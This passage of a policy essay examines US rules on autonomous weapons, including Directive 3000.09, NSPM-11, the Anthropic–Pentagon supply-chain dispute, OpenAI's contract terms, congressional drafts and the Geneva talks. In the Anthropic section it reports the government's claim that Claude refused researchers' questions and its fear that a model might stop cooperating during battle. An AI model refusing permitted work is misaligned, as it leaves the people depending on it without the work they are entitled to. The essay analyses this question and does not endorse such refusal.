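The directive attaches no number to "sufficient confidence." It does tie the standard to the stakes, since officials must test a weapon in line with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, much as p must be higher in Coleman's inequality when L is larger. But the department itself chooses the acceptable rate of unintended engagements. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing these engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Including the mission is sensible, because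 a weapon could otherwise meet the standard by never firing, but the directive does not say who must find the level acceptable.

The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a munition over a city call for different amounts of judgment, but it is hard to show that the department has broken a rule this vague.

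In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it isn't clear whether the commander's original decision still covers each strike, or whether he is accountable for any strike that breaks the law.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some weapons are exempt:

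| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has picked | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a crew supervises it | No |
| Drone that searches a front line for tanks and attacks them | Yes |
| The same drone, already approved, with substantially different software or a new kind of target | Yes, again |

Requiring three officials to approve a weapon offers less protection if their judgments aren't independent. Suppose each official rejects half of the unsuitable weapons and, by mistake, a tenth of the suitable ones. If they judge independently, only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the unsuitable weapons get through, along with 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the suitable ones. But the officials probably read the same test report. If the report misleads one of them, it will tend to mislead the others. In the worst case, half of the unsuitable weapons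 get through, the same share as with one official.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate chapter on testing, although Hegseth's new board may be able to set that aside too.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them, which can change faster than the hardware. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could remove that step without building anything new, although the directive forbids commanders to do so without specific approval.

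The armed forces have a good claim to know most of what matters, since they know the terrain and the enemy's tricks and have the test results. Their own soldiers may also die if a weapon fails. But they want the weapon, and outsiders can seldom check their decisions. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

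### The revision that President Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that to keep up with what AI systems can do.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. That week the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* was still discussing what the Pentagon should put in the new text. The department seems not to have published a revision by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. Either way, nobody outside the department can say what has changed, and Congress and the public can hold it only to the 2023 version.

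A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth to object to the hurry. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. According to DefenseScoop, he also warned that host countries might close their bases or airspace to the United States after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

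Supporters of an annual review can reply that a rule from 2023 barely covers software that plans operations or directs other weapons. Just Security wants the update to explain how the Pentagon's categories apply to such software, and CSIS would treat the software as part of the weapon. Both are good reasons to revise the rule. But rewriting it every year also gives the Pentagon a regular chance to drop whatever has become inconvenient, and if the Pentagon doesn't publish the result, nobody can object in time.

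### Legal reviews

Lawyers, as well as officials, review weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar reviews, including for modifications of existing weapons.

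A reviewer starts with what the weapon does and how the army plans to use it. He asks whether a treaty bans it outright, as one does for lasers designed to blind people. If not, he asks whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. He can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

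For a rifle, this review can leave out the decision to shoot, because the soldier makes that decision and the law deals with him separately. In an autonomous weapon, software makes the decision, so the lawyer has to find out from the testers how it will behave. Even good test results don't settle the legal question, because the law of war sets no maximum rate of wrongful engagements. If the testers report fewer than 1 in 1,000, the lawyer still has to judge whether attacks with the weapon distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is close to asking how much confidence is enough.

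Article 36 also leaves each state to review its own weapons. It sets up no outside body to check the reviews, and states need not publish the results. Few states are known to have a regular review procedure. A review may therefore improve a weapon when the government wants honest advice, but it will do little to restrain a government that doesn't.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of September 28, 2026, on weapons against small drones. The order calls for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request for such a weapon must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be enough for a gun that shoots down drones over a base, because a wrong decision will often destroy only a drone. The requirement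 to explain refusals is harder to defend unless approvals need an equally careful explanation, because a busy official will otherwise find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

### What Anthropic refused

The company that trained a model knows things about it that no general does, such as what it learned from and where it has failed. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over whether this knowledge entitles a company to restrict how an army uses its model. Anthropic's Claude had been the first commercial language model on the government's classified networks.

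Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

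Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that it should not knowingly supply a product that would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It did not reject such weapons in principle and allowed that the country might need them one day.

This is a serious argument. A developer sees failures that its customers never do, and Anthropic gave up money to make the point, so its warning is more credible than an assurance from a company with something to sell. Engineers in other trades are expected to speak up when they know a part will break. Anthropic also benefited, because a reputation for caution attracts some customers and employees, but it could have had the contract by keeping quiet.

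The Pentagon held that the law, not a vendor, sets the limits on what the armed forces may do. Its chief technology officer called it undemocratic for Anthropic to limit the military's use of Claude. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. A rifle manufacturer has no say in where soldiers take its rifles. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a commander would have to know them all before an operation, and any one company could block a lawful order.

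Software makes this worry stronger. A rifle works the same way after the sale whatever its maker thinks of the war, but an AI company trains its model to refuse some requests and can keep changing it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The Department of War feared that people would die if the model stopped cooperating during a battle.

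So both sides were calling Claude unreliable. Anthropic feared it would attack when it shouldn't, and the department feared it would refuse when it should act. A refusal can be a malfunction or the sort of judgment people hope for in a soldier, and a contract that permits every lawful use does not help anyone tell which.

The Pentagon's argument is incomplete because a lawful use can still be reckless. The main American rule on how well an autonomous weapon must work is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. When it asks companies to accept any use the law allows, it is therefore partly asking them to accept its own decisions about how well these weapons must work.

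Anthropic's argument also has a gap. A company that keeps its own model out of a weapon can't stop the army from arming a different one. If the replacement is worse, civilians near the target are in more danger. This doesn't oblige anyone to sell, but one company's refusal is a poor substitute for a rule that covers all companies.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February, accepting use of its models for all lawful purposes. It adopted the government's limit on autonomous weapons rather than setting its own, as Anthropic had. Under the terms OpenAI published, the department may not let the models direct such weapons on their own wherever law or department policy requires human control.

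How much the clause rules out depends on the government's rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which is less than human control of every attack. OpenAI maintained that the rules in force at the signing would still apply if the department later changed them. That would protect the clause against a looser directive, provided the company is willing to enforce it against its customer.

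The agreement also kept OpenAI's models on cloud servers and off devices such as drones. This may be the more useful protection, since a drone whose link the enemy has jammed cannot use a model on a distant server. The restriction applies however anyone interprets the word "lawful." But it does not prevent a model on a server from picking targets and sending them to a drone.

### The designation and the two rulings

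The department could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from another company, but Hegseth went further and announced at the end of February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He made the finding formal on March 3. Three days later, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The label also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

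Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and found the government's conduct retaliatory. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they interpret different statutes. As Steptoe explains, the San Francisco judge held that one statute applies only to a company with a bad motive, and that Anthropic had none. The appeals court did not dispute this. It read the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as covering a risk regardless of the company's motive. It asked only whether the department's worry was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson,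 thought the 2018 act also requires malicious intent. Neither court decided whether Claude is good enough to control a weapon.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, seventeen former officials from both parties' administrations supported the company. Vincent reports that they called the security finding a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also complained that the department had never weighed the risks of the two uses Anthropic refused.

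The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

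For future contracts, NSPM-11 may matter more than the lawsuit. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the memo orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict the government's use of its AI. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must prohibit vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies can get waivers for pressing needs, and the National Security Agency reportedly still uses Anthropic's Mythos model. This weakens the claim that the company is too dangerous to deal with, although an agency can reasonably accept a risk for one urgent purpose and reject it for others.

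The ban on disabling systems is the most persuasive part of the policy, because soldiers who depend on a program in battle should not lose it over a disagreement about terms. By contrast, a company that wrongly refuses to supply a system in the first place delays the army only while it looks for another supplier. Punishing the refusal does more harm, because it teaches the next developer who doubts his model to keep the doubt to himself. The three officials who review a weapon need to hear such doubts. They could require the maker to state in writing where its system fails, respond to that statement, and still make the decision themselves.

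### Congress and the 2027 defense bill

Legislators have the best claim to decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules, which came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted them.

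The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It also partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment." Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. After a wrongful attack, investigators could use these records to work out whether the software, the operator or the commander was at fault.

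Another section sets up a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be very useful, because wrongful attacks may be too rare for anyone to estimate their rate directly. A drone that locks onto an ambulance and then loses it reveals the same fault as one that attacks it, but without killing anyone. If near misses are 20 times as common as wrongful attacks, testers who count them will learn of a fault much sooner.

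The draft also forbids using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

The committee still favors autonomous weapons. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorsed its plans. The draft's weak point is that it relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that weapons work against a realistic enemy, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If the office has too few people to run its own trials, it will have to rely on the developer's.

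These sections may not become law. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the House and Senate were still working out a common version of the bill, and either side can drop a section. If these sections are dropped, they may return later. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

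Congress knows much less about any particular weapon than the Pentagon or the manufacturer does, and its members like defense jobs in their states, so it is better placed to set a standard than to apply one. It can decide how strong the evidence must be, pay for testers who don't work for the developer, and demand the results. But Congress is slow, and the executive branch carries on without it. The leaders of the project to create the Autonomous Warfare Command want new powers from Congress. If Congress does not provide them, according to the leaders' memo, which Vincent quotes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

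### The conference in Geneva

A legislature answers to its own voters, but the people near the target are usually foreigners, and only an agreement between states could give their governments a say in the decision. The natural place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva for five days in November 2026, after more than a decade of talks about autonomous weapons.

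They agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument," without deciding whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the agreement a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026.

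Most governments at the conference supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays reporting from the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate," so the mandate uses "develop" instead. Because the convention works by consensus, a few determined governments have a great deal of power over the wording.

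Both countries have argued for years that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The argument has some merit. An army that attacks civilians with a drone is breaking the law whether or not a person chose the targets, and a ban written too early could prohibit weapons that turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector who examines a drone like the Altius cannot tell whether its owner will still require an operator's approval next week. But the two governments are among those with the most to lose from a ban, and the existing law leaves each to judge its own weapons.

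The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Anews reports that the organization appealed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, because nobody can predict every action of a learned system. Under a strict reading, the ban would cover nearly all weapons that use such a system, and under a loose one, only those whose makers admit they don't understand them. The experts could make the ban workable by specifying what a user must be able to predict, such as the kinds of object a weapon will attack and the area it will stay in, and how much testing must support the prediction. A ban on targeting people is easier to apply, because investigators can often learn from the wreckage what a program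 was designed to find, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. They did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had failed to produce a ban. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and five European countries that border Russia have since withdrawn because they feared an invasion. The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty on them, and their frightened neighbors would probably be tempted to leave it.

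Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office is also concerned that autonomous weapons aimed at people will reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Such groups do not sign treaties, but they mostly use what states and companies have built, and a ban could make that harder to get.

Even here, the people at risk have only indirect representation. Ukraine and Russia both belong to the convention. Ukraine's government therefore represents the families in the Zaporizhzhia apartment building, but it negotiates with the government that launched the drone, and its own army wants autonomous drones too.
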